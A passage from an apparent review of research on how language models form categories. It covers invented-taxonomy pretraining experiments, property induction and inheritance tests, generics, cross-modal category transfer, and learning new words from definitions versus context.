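Researchers have run the kind of deletion test needed here, but for grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) compares otherwise identical models trained on complete and filtered text. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) uses deliberately broad filters to remove direct evidence for two grammatical rules, then checks a sample of the remaining sentences by hand. The filters removed only 0.22% and 0.067% of the sentences. A filter for category statements would be harder to write, because writers can name a category in many ways. The counting would take little computing power,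 though. Nava and Wyart's count took about 48 hours on one Apple computer without a separate graphics processor.

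## An invented taxonomy mixed into pretraining

*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) invented eight things and described them in sentences that never name their categories. Because the things were invented, the researchers could write all the text about them instead of deleting statements of category from real text. They mixed the sentences into the pretraining text of existing language models and tested whether the models came to treat the things as belonging to categories.

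### Property induction

Someone who learns that robins have sesamoid bones will probably expect sparrows to have them too, but will be much less sure about whales. Extending a newly learned property from one thing to others is called property induction. Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues studied what makes such inferences convincing in *Category-based induction*, with examples like "Grizzly bears love onions. Therefore, all bears love onions." Experimenters often choose a "blank" property, one that their subjects know nothing about, so the subjects have to rely on how they think the animals are related.

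This kind of test can reveal a category that has no name, because it doesn't have to mention the category. Such a test was missing for the group of Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland that Xiong and Staab found in BERT. *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) had already used it to test language models on real animals. But for real animals, nobody knows which sentences taught the model that robins and sparrows belong together.

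### Eight invented things

The eight things are the end points of a tree that splits them into two halves of four, then splits each half into two pairs, and finally splits each pair. Each branching point has two attributes that all the things below it share. Each thing therefore has six shared attributes: two that all eight have, two that its half has, and two that its pair has. It shares all six with its partner, four with the other two things in its half, and two with the things in the other half.

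The taxonomy can be written as a formal context, a table with eight rows and 14 columns, and Formal Concept Analysis would recover the tree from it perfectly. The question is whether next-token prediction does something similar.

All the names are pseudowords, so the models can't have seen them before. The things have names like "bisder" and "ruper", and each attribute is a verb with an adverb, such as "gruffles deakly". The researchers put these into 30 templates to make sentences like "Research confirms that bisder gruffles deakly" and "Experts have long noted that bisder tends to gruffle deakly". None of the sentences specifies what kind of thing a bisder is.

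The models came from two families, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion). The developers of both families have released versions saved at many points in training, so Sobotka and colleagues could resume pretraining partway through. At each of 5,000 training steps, a model processed a batch of 32 text sequences and then adjusted its parameters. Four of the sequences contained sentences about the invented things, and the other 28 came from the model's original training text. The four were mostly padding, so the invented sentences made up only about 2–4% of the tokens. But every batch included every fact, so each model processed each fact at least 5,000 times.

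Three of the four sequences each covered one level of the tree and mentioned all eight things. Appearing in the same sequence therefore gave no clue about which things belong together. A model could learn the groupings only from which attributes went with which names.

### The induction advantage

The fourth sequence contained the attributes for the test. Suppose that bisder and ruper are a pair. The text says that bisder chubbles bragely, but doesn't say this of ruper. Each of the six things outside the pair also has its own attribute. One of them, for example, chubbles rourly. If a model has learned that bisder and ruper belong together, it should assign a higher probability to "ruper chubbles bragely" than to "ruper chubbles rourly".

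The induction advantage measures this preference. If E is the thing in question (ruper), P is its partner's attribute, and C₁ to C₆ are the attributes of the six other things, then

induction advantage = log p(P | E) − average of log p(Cᵢ | E)

which the researchers average over 12 sentence templates, ten of which do not occur in the training text. To take invented numbers, suppose the model has read "ruper chubbles" and gives "bragely" a probability of 0.04 and each of the other six adverbs 0.01. The induction advantage is then log 0.04 − log 0.01 = log 4, or about 1.39. A model that had no idea which things belong together would score around zero.

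All seven attributes use the same verb, and the adverbs have the same number of tokens, so no phrase has an unfair advantage from being short or familiar. The researchers added the shared verb because some of the names had unwanted associations. "Cokol", for example, resembles *sokol*, the Czech word for falcon.

### What the models learned

The text stated that bisder chubbles bragely, and the probability of that statement rose the most in both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B. The probability that ruper also chubbles bragely rose less, but stayed well above the probability that ruper chubbles like something outside its pair. This held across three runs, each with new pseudowords in new positions on the tree.

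The researchers then removed the shared attributes from the training text and kept the test attributes. Without the shared attributes, the models were no more likely to extend an attribute to its owner's partner than to anything else, so the preference must have come from the shared attributes.

They also looked for the tree inside the models. They took the numbers that represent each thing in a middle layer and used a clustering program to pair the most similar things, then the most similar pairs, and so on. This recovered the tree exactly for OLMo 2 1B and almost exactly for Pythia 160M. Neither model gave the right tree before the training. The program always produces a tree of this shape, so only the placement of the eight names could be wrong. The names can be arranged in 315 ways, so a perfect match by luck is unlikely, although the published trees come from a single run.

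### The theory of Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) had shown in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* that a much simpler network should behave this way. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its attributes, such as flying. A hidden layer between the two represents each item as a list of numbers. The network is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds, so the equations for how it learns can be solved.

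Singular value decomposition, the technique that compressed the table of Hearst patterns, breaks a table of items and attributes into separate distinctions, such as animals against plants or birds against fish. Each distinction has a strength s, which is higher when more items and attributes follow it. The time that the network needs to learn a distinction is roughly

t = (τ / s) · ln(s / ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the small value at which the distinction starts. Strong distinctions therefore come first. In a hierarchy these are the broad ones, which is also the order that Nava and Wyart derived from word counts. The effect requires a hidden layer. Without one, the network learns all the distinctions at about the same time.

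Suppose the network now learns that item i has a new attribute. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the lists of numbers for items i and j in the hidden layer, it expects item j to have the attribute to the degree

(hᵢ · hⱼ) / (hᵢ · hᵢ)

This is 1 if the two lists are identical, and lower if the items have less in common.

For the shared attributes of the eight invented things, the strengths are 5.3 for what all eight have in common, 3.5 for the division into halves, and 2 for the division of each half into pairs. The table shows how far a new attribute of bisder should spread at three stages of learning.

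| What the network has learned | To ruper | To the other two in the same half | To the four in the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what all eight share | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The two halves as well | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| The pairs as well | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

At first the network extends the attribute to everything, then mainly to one half, and finally mainly to ruper. Saxe and colleagues point out that children's inferences also become more specific with age. The network extends attributes to items that are similar because they share attributes. It has no unit that stands for a category and no rule about categories.

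It wasn't obvious that this would carry over to language models, which are not linear and have to extract the attributes from sentences. Sobotka and colleagues found that it does, at least in outline. The more of the tree two things shared, the more similar their representations became. However, the induction advantage is a fairly coarse test of the theory because it averages over all six things outside the pair. It therefore can't show whether an attribute spreads more easily between things in the same half than between things in different halves, as the theory predicts (0.37 against 0.14).

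### Earlier training, size and forgetting

Models that had been through ordinary pretraining for longer learned the categories better. For both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, starting from a later saved version produced a larger induction advantage, with a few exceptions. Shared attributes are therefore more useful to a model that has already learned a good deal of English, perhaps because it can better work out which thing each attribute in a sentence describes.

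Larger models did worse when trained on the same amount of text. Among the Pythia models, the smallest had one of the strongest preferences for the right category, and OLMo 2 7B had a weaker preference than OLMo 2 1B. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise each fact so quickly that they gain little from grouping the things. The larger Pythia models did memorise the facts faster, and they had a smaller induction advantage over the first 1,000 steps.

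The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is only a correlation. The eight things have only 48 shared facts, which even the smallest model could surely store, so the explanation has to depend on speed, not capacity. Each model also kept the learning rate of its original training run, so the models may have differed in more than size. One could test the explanation by giving the larger models more text, or more things to learn about, and checking whether they catch up. The result would matter for the distributional hypothesis because most models people use today have far more than 7 billion parameters.

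After the 5,000 steps, the researchers continued training on ordinary text alone, and the models forgot both the facts and the categories within a few hundred steps. This is somewhat unrealistic, because a real word like "owl" keeps appearing in ordinary text. But a rare word may well be absent for long stretches, and when the researchers spread the invented sentences more thinly, the models failed to learn even the stated facts. The researchers also used the much larger batches of Pythia's original training, which reduced the invented sentences to about 0.1% of the tokens. The models still developed a preference for the right category, but more slowly.

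### Changing the categories

In a further experiment, the models first learned one tree and then a second, which put the same names in different groups with new shared attributes. The preference for the old groups faded. The models learned the new groups, but less well than models that had never seen the old ones, apparently because they retained something of the first tree that interfered with learning the second.

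The researchers also tested whether models could use the categories for attributes that appear only in the prompt. This is closer to the experiments on people, who already know the categories when they hear about a new attribute. The researchers trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on the shared attributes alone, then listed the test attributes in the prompt. After a few repetitions of the list, the models preferred to give ruper its partner's attribute. The test attributes weren't in the training text this time, so they can't have influenced how the models grouped the things.

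When the prompt described a different grouping, the models began to follow the prompt as more examples were added, even though they had seen far more evidence for the old grouping in training.

### A comparison of attributes with category names

Sobotka and colleagues provide direct evidence that shared attributes are enough for a language model to form categories that no sentence names. The model used the connection between ruper and bisder even though "Ruper chubbles" doesn't mention any of the attributes they share. This answers the doubt that a model might have no nameless concept and only combine two lists of attributes when a question calls for it.

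But the case is small and clean. There are eight things, no exceptions, and no missing attributes. Sobotka and colleagues expect a larger or noisier tree to weaken the effect without reversing it. The theory of Saxe and colleagues suggests that it could also disappear. For categories that don't overlap, they calculate a coherence score:

C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] · (items in the category × its attributes) / √(all items × all attributes)

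where p is the chance that a member has one of the category's attributes, and q is the chance of finding an attribute where no category predicts it. If C is 1 or less, their network doesn't learn the category at all. Take 1,000 items and 1,600 attributes, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2. A category of 40 items with 40 attributes scores 1.26, so the network learns it. One of 30 items with 30 attributes scores 0.71, and the network misses it.

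The text also states every attribute outright, in general sentences like those in an encyclopaedia. In most writing, readers have to infer what owls do from sentences about particular owls. The experiment doesn't show that models can learn categories from that kind of evidence.

Most importantly, no group of models learned the category names, so the study can't show which route works better. Sobotka and colleagues remark that a label like "is an animal" is formally just another attribute that several things share. That is true of the table, but a model might treat the label differently. Psychologists disagree about the same question in infants. *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* describes a neural network model in which a shared label makes objects more similar, yet acts more like a marker of the category than like one more feature. It isn't certain that labels help people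 learn categories. FORRT's *Language is not Just for Talking*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failed 2026 attempt to reproduce a well-known finding that labels help.

Two other studies come close to the missing comparison. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) trained small models from scratch on simple stories with added sentences about invented groups, such as the valins. One model was trained only on general statements ("valins are poor"), another only on descriptions of individual valins, and others on exceptions or a mixture. The model trained on general statements was better at keeping the basic rule. In 90% of checks, it linked the attribute to the bare name at least about as strongly as to the name with an irrelevant detail added, compared with 56% for the model trained on individuals. But it was worse at responding to details that should make the attribute more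 likely (3% against 29%). The mixture did best overall, by a small margin. However, the training data for all of these models included the group's name, so the study compares ways of learning about a named category.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, did tell a model the categories. They further trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on an invented hierarchy, with statements like "gruds are a type of abmes". In the hardest test, the text gave only the broader category that a category belongs to, and the model had to infer everything else about it. The test was still very difficult for the model after training. This is some evidence against the idea that a single statement of category teaches a lot, but the study had no comparison group that learned from attributes alone.

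A proper comparison could reuse the eight invented things. One group of models would train on the text as it is. A second group would train on a version that replaces each shared attribute with a category name, so "bisder gruffles deakly" might become "bisder is a florp". Every branching point has two attributes, so it would need two synonymous names. Both texts would then have the same number of sentences about each thing and the same information about the tree. A third group would get neither names nor shared attributes, and a fourth would get both. All four groups would learn that bisder chubbles bragely, and the researchers would measure how much probability each assigns to "ruper chubbles bragely".

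The number of sentences should also vary, from a handful to thousands. If the definitional hypothesis is right, models trained on category names should need far fewer sentences than models trained on attributes. Starting from both untrained and well-trained models would also be worthwhile. To an untrained model, "is a florp" is just another string of words, so names and attributes should work about equally well. If names worked better only in well-trained models, this would suggest that models learn from ordinary text how to use a statement that something belongs to a category.

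## How models pass properties from a category to its members

In the invented taxonomy, a new attribute spread sideways, from bisder to ruper. Attributes can also pass down from a category to its members. Someone who hears that birds have a certain hormone will expect robins to have it too. Psychologists, who usually call attributes "properties", call this property inheritance.

Researchers can use property inheritance to test whether a model treats category membership as a rule, as a definition would suggest, or as a matter of degree, as similarity would. They can tell the model that birds have an invented property and see whether it extends the property to penguins as readily as to robins.

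The result bears on what kind of concept the model has, and only indirectly on where the concept came from. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) describes a 1998 finding by the psychologist Steven Sloman that people more readily extended a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that penguins are birds. Someone had surely told most of them that penguins are birds, so explicit statements don't guarantee rule-like reasoning. Xiong and Staab's use of a cut-off shows that rule-like reasoning doesn't require explicit statements either.

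### COMPS and its distracting sentences

Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, tested whether models can apply a category that the text has just stated. COMPS consists of minimal pairs, which differ only in the thing that gets the property. In the simplest version, a model passes if

log p("can fly" | "A robin") > log p("can fly" | "A penguin")

The harder versions use invented words, so memorizing the phrase "robins can fly" doesn't help. The hardest ones add a second invented word as a distraction. The table shows average accuracy on animals for 22 models, from small versions of BERT to GPT-J (6 billion parameters). Random guessing would give 50%.

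| Version | Text before the property | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known animals | none | robin or penguin | 67.1% |
| Invented word | "A wug is a robin" or "A wug is a penguin" | the two texts | 68.9% |
| Distraction first | "A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin." | wug or dax | 59.2% |
| Distraction in between | "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin." | wug or dax | 47.2% |

The distraction hurt large GPT-type models most. When it came between the robin and the question, GPT-J scored up to 26 points below chance, because it tended to give the property to whichever invented word came last. Even the 68.9% slightly overstates how well the models pass on properties. When a model wrongly preferred "a penguin can fly", it still gave the right answer about the wug 41% of the time, so in those cases it can't have been passing on what it had learned about robins.

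This matters for the definitional hypothesis because "A wug is a robin" is an explicit statement of category. A model that can't connect such a statement with the right word could learn little from it. But the failure depended heavily on the models and on how the researchers asked. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, repeated the hardest test on 12 models with up to 13 billion parameters, most of them newer. The models that had only learned to predict text were still at chance on average without help, but they did about as well as on known animals when given instructions and six worked examples.

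When the researchers asked which of the two invented things had the property, several of those models still used a shortcut, choosing by position according to the order used in the examples. Models trained further to follow instructions were consistently above chance, although one of them, OLMo 7B Instruct, favoured the first word. All of these models are far smaller than today's best, so the original failure doesn't show how the best models would perform.

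COMPS is still useful for testing very small models. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) started a model's word embeddings from images and reports an average gain of 3.65 points with one invented word, but gains of only 0.15 and 0.04 points with distractions.

### Dolphins, fish and mammals

In their property induction study, also from 2022, Misra and colleagues taught models new facts through training instead of in a prompt. They first trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT to judge whether sentences like "a cat has fur" are true. Then they trained each model on a new fact, such as "a robin can dax", until it classified the fact correctly, and measured the probability it gave to "a sparrow can dax" being true. They reset the model before the next trial.

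In each of 2,400 trials, each model learned that one to five animals had an invented property. All three models extended the property more strongly to animals in the same category, such as other birds, than to animals outside it. This held even when the animals outside the category were the ones whose embeddings were most similar to those of the animals the model had learned about.

One test used the dolphin, whale, turtle, slug, snail and hippo, which each share more properties with animals in another category than with animals in their own. All three models were still more likely to apply a new fact about one of these animals to members of its own category. A model that relied only on the number of shared properties would apply a new fact about dolphins to fish more than to other mammals.

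The simplest version of the distributional account has trouble explaining this, but the definitional account can explain it easily. Writers may rarely state that a tiger is a mammal, but they often state that a dolphin is one, because readers might think otherwise. The six animals are therefore probably among those whose categories are stated most often in the training text.

The preference has other possible explanations. The researchers' list of properties includes some category statements, such as "is a mammal", so the first stage of training may have taught the models some of the categories. Counting shared properties also gives each one the same weight, but breathing air or feeding young on milk may be stronger evidence of a dolphin's category than having fins. Misra and colleagues say that they can't identify the source of the preference.

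### Separating membership from similarity

Rodriguez and colleagues designed their test so that similarity would often be a poor guide to category membership. They used 2,016 true pairs of a category and a member, such as bird and robin, and 2,016 false pairs. In half of the false pairs, the two concepts were as similar as possible, and in the other half they were as dissimilar as possible.

The researchers measured similarity in two ways, using embeddings of word meanings learned from text and people's judgements about which of three things is the odd one out. On the second measure, the penguin has a similarity of 0.82 to "bird", but the bee has 0.92. A model that relied on similarity alone would therefore extend a property of birds to bees before penguins.

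The prompts asked questions like "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that penguins are daxable?" The researchers compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

This table gives the results for the measure based on people's judgements. The last two columns come from an experiment on the models' internal states.

| Model | Correct answers | Correlation of "Yes" with similarity | Successful swaps, all pairs | Successful swaps, hard pairs |
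|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 0.59 | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 0.62 | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0.68 | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 0.65 | 85% | 67% |

With the text-based measure, the models answered 84–90% of the questions correctly, and the correlations were lower, at 0.26–0.42. On both measures, the average probability of "Yes" was mostly above one half for members, even dissimilar ones, and seldom above it for outsiders, even similar ones. The exception was Llama 3, whose average was above one half for outsiders that people find similar to the category. Membership mostly determined the answer, but within each group, higher similarity made "Yes" more likely.

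The correlations in the table probably exaggerate the effect of similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues represented a category such as "bird" by averaging its members, which automatically makes members more similar to it than outsiders are, so some of the correlation reflects membership. The comparisons within each group are better evidence that similarity has its own effect.

#### Swapping part of a model's internal state

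Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether a property of birds applies to robins, and no when asked about orchids. If part of its internal state records whether an item belongs to the category, copying that part from the orchid question into the robin question should change the answer from yes to no. The researchers used distributed alignment search to learn from 3,000 examples which part to copy. They then counted how often copying it produced the expected answer on other pairs.

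The swaps worked best in the middle layers, around the last token of the second noun. As a control, the researchers replaced "Yes" and "No" with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view". The swaps then worked less well, which suggests that the method had found something the model uses and hadn't just fitted the examples.

On the hard pairs in the table, which are dissimilar members and similar outsiders, the success rate of the swaps fell by 17 or 18 points, and by 3 to 5 points with the text-based measure. If the copied part recorded only membership, the swaps should have worked just as well on these pairs. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models do not store membership separately from similarity.

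Some of this drop may just repeat the behavioural result. Similarity pushes a model towards the wrong answer on these pairs, and a swap is unlikely to produce the right answer on a pair the model would have got wrong anyway.

The results rule out a model that uses only overall similarity, but not one that learned its categories from attributes. Penguins have feathers and beaks, and bees do not, so a model that gives most weight to the attributes birds share would separate the two without reading that a penguin is a bird. The results are therefore compatible with Xiong and Staab's narrower version of the distributional hypothesis, which is about attributes.

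#### "All birds" and "birds"

The wording of the prompts may also explain part of the effect. "Birds are daxable" doesn't strictly mean that every bird is, so a careful reader could make an exception for penguins. Linguists call such sentences generics. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, found that models treat generics differently from statements about every member of a category. They asked two versions of Qwen3-VL, which accepts text and images, questions such as whether "my bear" has a hormone, given that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" have it.

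Both versions were most likely to answer yes after "all bears", less likely after "bears", and least likely after "some bears". Adults and children aged four and over show the same order. In the middle layers of the larger version, "every bear" was close to "all bears" and far from "some bears". Repeating the test by Rodriguez and colleagues with "all birds" would show whether similarity still matters when the premise allows no exceptions.

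### Principled and merely statistical generalisations

Generics pose a further problem for anyone learning from explicit statements, because they can be true for different reasons. "Airplanes have wings" is true because of what an airplane is, while "Airplanes have passengers" is true only because most of them happen to carry some. Psychologists call the first a principled generalisation and the second a statistical one. Because the two have the same grammar, some psychologists have argued that people can't learn the difference by association and must have a built-in sensitivity to it.

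Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested 208 generics, such as "Airplanes have wings." Some people rated each statement alone, from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true), and others rated it with a reason added, as in "Because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings." Adding the reason lowered the average rating only from 2.9 to 2.6 for the statement about wings, but from 1.8 to 0.6 for the one about passengers.

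For six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, the researchers measured the similarity between the embeddings of the thing and the property. Similarity was higher for principled properties, but the difference largely disappeared once they controlled for how common the property is among members. These models had apparently learned which properties are common but not which are essential. GPT-3.5, which rated the sentences directly, barely made the distinction after the same control (t = 2.05), while GPT-4 made it clearly (t = 5.18). GPT-4's ratings also had a correlation of 0.61 with people's, compared with 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.21–0.28 for the BERT-type models.

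These failures come from old models. The paper went online in July 2026, but it comes from a 2024 conference, and the newest model in it is GPT-4. The comparison with the six older models is also not quite fair, because the researchers never asked those models to rate anything. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is more convincing because both answered the same questions.

More recent models make the distinction too. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, tested 12 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash from September 2026. Every model rated principled properties as more characteristic of a kind than properties that are merely common. To see whether this affects which generics the models accept, the researchers started from a formula that an earlier study had fitted to people's judgements:

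A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is how acceptable the generic is, from −3 to +3. P is prevalence, from 0 to 100. C is cue validity, from −3 to +3, which measures how strongly the property points to this kind rather than others. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" has a low prevalence, say 10, but a high cue validity, say 2. The formula then gives A = 0.71, so people should accept the sentence even though a given mosquito probably doesn't carry malaria. A learner that treated such statements as rules would attribute malaria to far too many mosquitoes.

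The formula wrongly predicts that people will accept "Canadians are right-handed", giving it a score of 1.27 from a prevalence of 90 and a cue validity of −2. Most of the larger models in the study also reject the sentence, and nearly all the models rate right-handedness as uncharacteristic of Canadians. For most of the larger and reasoning models, prevalence and cue validity explained only 3–24% of the variation in acceptance. This rose to 33–50% when the analysis included how characteristic and how striking the property is, and nearly all of the gain came from how characteristic it is. Much of the variation this explains is also explained by whether the model judges the sentence to be true.

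So a model can learn the distinction, but it is unclear whether it does so from definitions or from ordinary word use. A definition of an airplane is likely to mention wings and unlikely to mention passengers, so a model could learn the difference from it fairly directly. A model could also learn it from ordinary use, because writers describe an empty plane without comment but treat a missing wing as unusual. Neither study changed the training text, so their results don't show which source the models learned from.

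### Category names withheld from image training

If a language model has learned from text that crows are birds, it should be able to apply this outside text. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* tests this by connecting a language model to an image model trained only on pictures. The researchers froze both models and trained only a small network between them, using questions such as "Is there a crow in this image?" In the strictest version, the correct labels named only specific things, such as crows and parrots, and never any of the 53 broader categories, such as birds. The researchers then asked the combined model whether new pictures of crows and parrots contained a bird.

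With Qwen3-8B as the language model, the average F1 score for the missing categories was 78.4, compared with 39.2 for always giving the more common answer. Smaller models also did better than chance. A language model with random parameters still learned to recognise the specific things, but its performance on the missing categories was close to chance. The connection between crows and birds must therefore have come from the trained model's exposure to text.

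The researchers then tested whether the model was only applying the rule "if it is a crow, it is a bird". They shuffled the labels across categories, so that "crow" might go with pictures of kayaks and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus. A model using only the rule should score the same after this change, but the score fell to 50.0. When they shuffled labels only within categories, so that "crow" might go with pictures of penguins, the score was 79.8, about the same as without shuffling. They conclude that the members of a category have to look alike for the knowledge to carry over.

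The language model may still have the rule. It receives numbers from the connecting network, not the word "crow". If pictures of kayaks and hummus are both supposed to count as birds, the network may learn to produce the right yes or no for each label without producing anything that the language model treats as a crow, so the rule would have nothing to apply to.

A smaller experiment fits this explanation. The researchers swapped the labels of whole categories, so that all the bird names went with pictures of school supplies and vice versa. The pictures under each set of names still resembled each other but no longer matched the names. The score for the missing categories was 51.5 with the swap and 57.5 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The baseline was 34.7. The model had evidently learned from text which names belong together under "bird", and could apply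 this even to pictures of the wrong things.

The language model may have learned this from sentences stating that crows are birds, from the ways people write about crows, or from both. Repeating the experiment with a language model trained on text without statements that crows are birds would help to separate the two sources. Researchers could then use the pictures to test whether the model still connects crows with the word "bird". The word-count calculation suggested that this connection might depend on explicit statements.

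## Learning a new word from a definition or from example sentences

The word "crow" appears so often in a model's training data that it is hard to tell what the model learned from definitions and what it learned from ordinary sentences. This is easier with a new word, because researchers can give the same model either a definition or a few sentences that use the word, and compare what it learns.

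### How many words a reader of definitions needs first

A definition helps only a reader who knows the words in it. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of "Schadenfreude", which an English speaker who knows "glee" and "misfortune" can learn from the definition "glee at another's misfortune". Since nobody can learn every word from a definition, the researchers wanted to know how many words a reader must learn by other means before they can learn the rest from a dictionary.

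They treated each dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word being defined. A word is definable from a set U if every word in its definition either belongs to U or is definable from U. U is a grounding set if every word outside U is definable from U.

The difficulty comes from circular definitions. If a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", someone who knows neither word can't learn either from the dictionary. A grounding set must therefore contain at least one word from every circle. Any such set is also enough, because a reader who knows it can always find an unknown word whose definition uses only known ones.

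Many words can't belong to the smallest grounding set because they appear in no definition. Once these words and their definitions are removed, other words no longer appear in any remaining definition, so the researchers repeated the process until there were no more words to remove. The remaining words, which they call the kernel, made up 7–8% of two dictionaries for learners of English and 12% of both Merriam-Webster and WordNet. In a toy example from *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), a reader who knows the kernel can learn "color" and "eatable" first, then "fruit", "red" and "yellow", and finally "apple", "banana" and "tomato".

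The smallest grounding sets are smaller still, at about 1% of the dictionary, or roughly 1,000 words out of 100,000. Every dictionary has a huge number of these sets. Picard, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2009) found in *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* that people learn the kernel words earlier than the rest of the dictionary, and that these words are more concrete.

The words that a reader can't learn from definitions could therefore be a very small part of the vocabulary, though one percent is probably too low in practice. The calculation ignores grammar words and word order, and *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) points out that it also assumes every word in a definition has its first listed meaning. Even professional lexicographers find it hard to work from a small vocabulary. The two learners' dictionaries were supposed to define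 everything using 2,000 common words, but Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that both used other words too.

### What people learn from context

Ordinary sentences can also contain words the reader doesn't know. In *Rapid learning of word meanings from distributional and morpho-syntactic cues*, De Luca and Lupyan tested how many of the other words in a text readers need to know to work out the meaning of a new one. They replaced some words in a children's story about a cricket with rare English words for readers to learn, such as "auscult" and "lollop". They then replaced part of the remaining vocabulary, apart from grammar words, with invented words. After reading the story, 246 adults chose a meaning for each rare word from nine options.

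| Other content words replaced | Accuracy on meaning |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 59% |
| 90% | 44% |
| All | 45% |
| Reader never saw the story | 41% |

Readers still learned something when more than half of the surrounding content words were nonsense. When 90% or more were replaced, they did not do significantly better than people who hadn't read the story. But when De Luca and Lupyan first asked whether the word was a noun, verb or adjective, even the story with no real content words helped (50% against 39%). In another experiment, 38% of the people who read a nonsense version worked out that "stronk" meant an insect, compared with none of those who hadn't read it.

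These readers already knew English grammar, so they could tell from "he thecked up" that thecking is something a person or animal does. Context can evidently give a reader a rough idea of many words at once, before any of them is clear. This makes the regress less of a problem for learning from use, since the learner doesn't need to fully understand one word before starting on the next.

The rate at which children learn words is also evidence against formal definitions as the main source. De Luca and Lupyan cite estimates from the 1980s that schoolchildren learn between 600 and over 3,000 words a year, too many for dictionaries and direct instruction to explain. This is weaker evidence against explicit statements in general, because a storybook can include the phrase "herons and other birds" without being meant to teach vocabulary.

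### The nonce and chimera tests

Two tests from 2017 became the standard way to measure how well a program learns a new word from very little text. One uses definitions and the other uses ordinary sentences.

Herbelot and Baroni (2017), in *High-risk learning*, built the definitional nonce test from Wikipedia articles with one-word titles. (A nonce is a word invented for a single occasion.) The program has already learned embeddings for 259,376 words. To test it on "insulin", for example, the researchers set that word's embedding aside and make the program relearn the word from the first sentence of its article, "Insulin is a peptide hormone produced by beta cells in the pancreas." They then rank all the original embeddings by closeness to the new one. Ideally, the original embedding for "insulin" comes first.

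Lazaridou and colleagues created the chimera test, which imitates coming across a new word in ordinary reading. Each chimera is a mixture of two real things, such as a "valtuor", a cross between cucumber and celery. The program gets two, four or six sentences containing "cucumber" or "celery" from a large corpus, with the real word replaced by "valtuor". One sentence mentions canned sardines and valtuor in a sandwich. People who have read the same sentences rate how similar a valtuor is to things such as rhubarb, onions and limousines. The program's score is the correlation between its ratings and theirs.

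Herbelot and Baroni ran three methods on both tests:

| Method | Definition: median rank of the original embedding | Chimera, 2 sentences | 4 sentences | 6 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, normal settings | 111,012 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sum of the other words' embeddings | 861 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Nonce2Vec | 623 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

With its normal settings, word2vec learned almost nothing from a definition. Its median rank was not much better than the 130,000 or so expected from random guessing. Word2vec learns in small steps over many sentences, so a single sentence barely moves the new word's vector from its random starting point. Herbelot and Baroni's program, Nonce2Vec, starts from the sum of the other words' vectors and takes initial steps 40 times as large. It adjusts only the new word's vector, so that one odd sentence can't distort the vectors of the other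 words.

Adding up the embeddings of the other words did nearly as well. For "insulin", this means adding "peptide", "hormone", "pancreas" and the rest, ignoring word order and grammar words such as "is a". The definition works here because it puts several closely related words in one sentence. Good results on this test therefore don't show that a program can use a statement that something belongs to a category.

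Nonce2Vec improved on the sum for definitions but not for chimeras. Herbelot and Baroni suggest that the randomly selected chimera sentences are often uninformative, and that the best one may come too late, when the program is already taking smaller steps. This is plausible, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because the definitional test measures whether a definition leads to the same embedding as all of Wikipedia, while the chimera test measures whether the program's output matches people's ratings of something that doesn't exist. *A La Carte Embedding* (2018) also reports a larger improvement on the definitional test and attributes it to the scoring, because its method is trained to reproduce existing embeddings and not human ratings.

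### How informative a single context can be

Chimera scores average over good and bad sentences. Wang, Roller and Erk (2017), in *Distributional Modeling on a Diet*, looked at contexts one at a time. They gave a program lists of properties for about 400 everyday things at a time, and it learned from the British National Corpus which properties go with which contexts. For example, things that people undo are often clothes. They then gave it one context of a word whose properties it hadn't been given, such as being the object of "undo", and it ranked 220 properties by how likely they were to apply.

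A perfect ranking scores 1, and ranking properties by how common they are scores 0.16. The best version of the program averaged 0.21 from a single context, compared with 0.36 when it used all of the word's contexts in the corpus. Scores varied widely between contexts. For "gown", the context "undo" scored 0.70 and "contemplate" scored 0.01. From "undo" alone, the program's top guesses were that a gown is clothing, is long, is made of material, comes in different colours and has sleeves.

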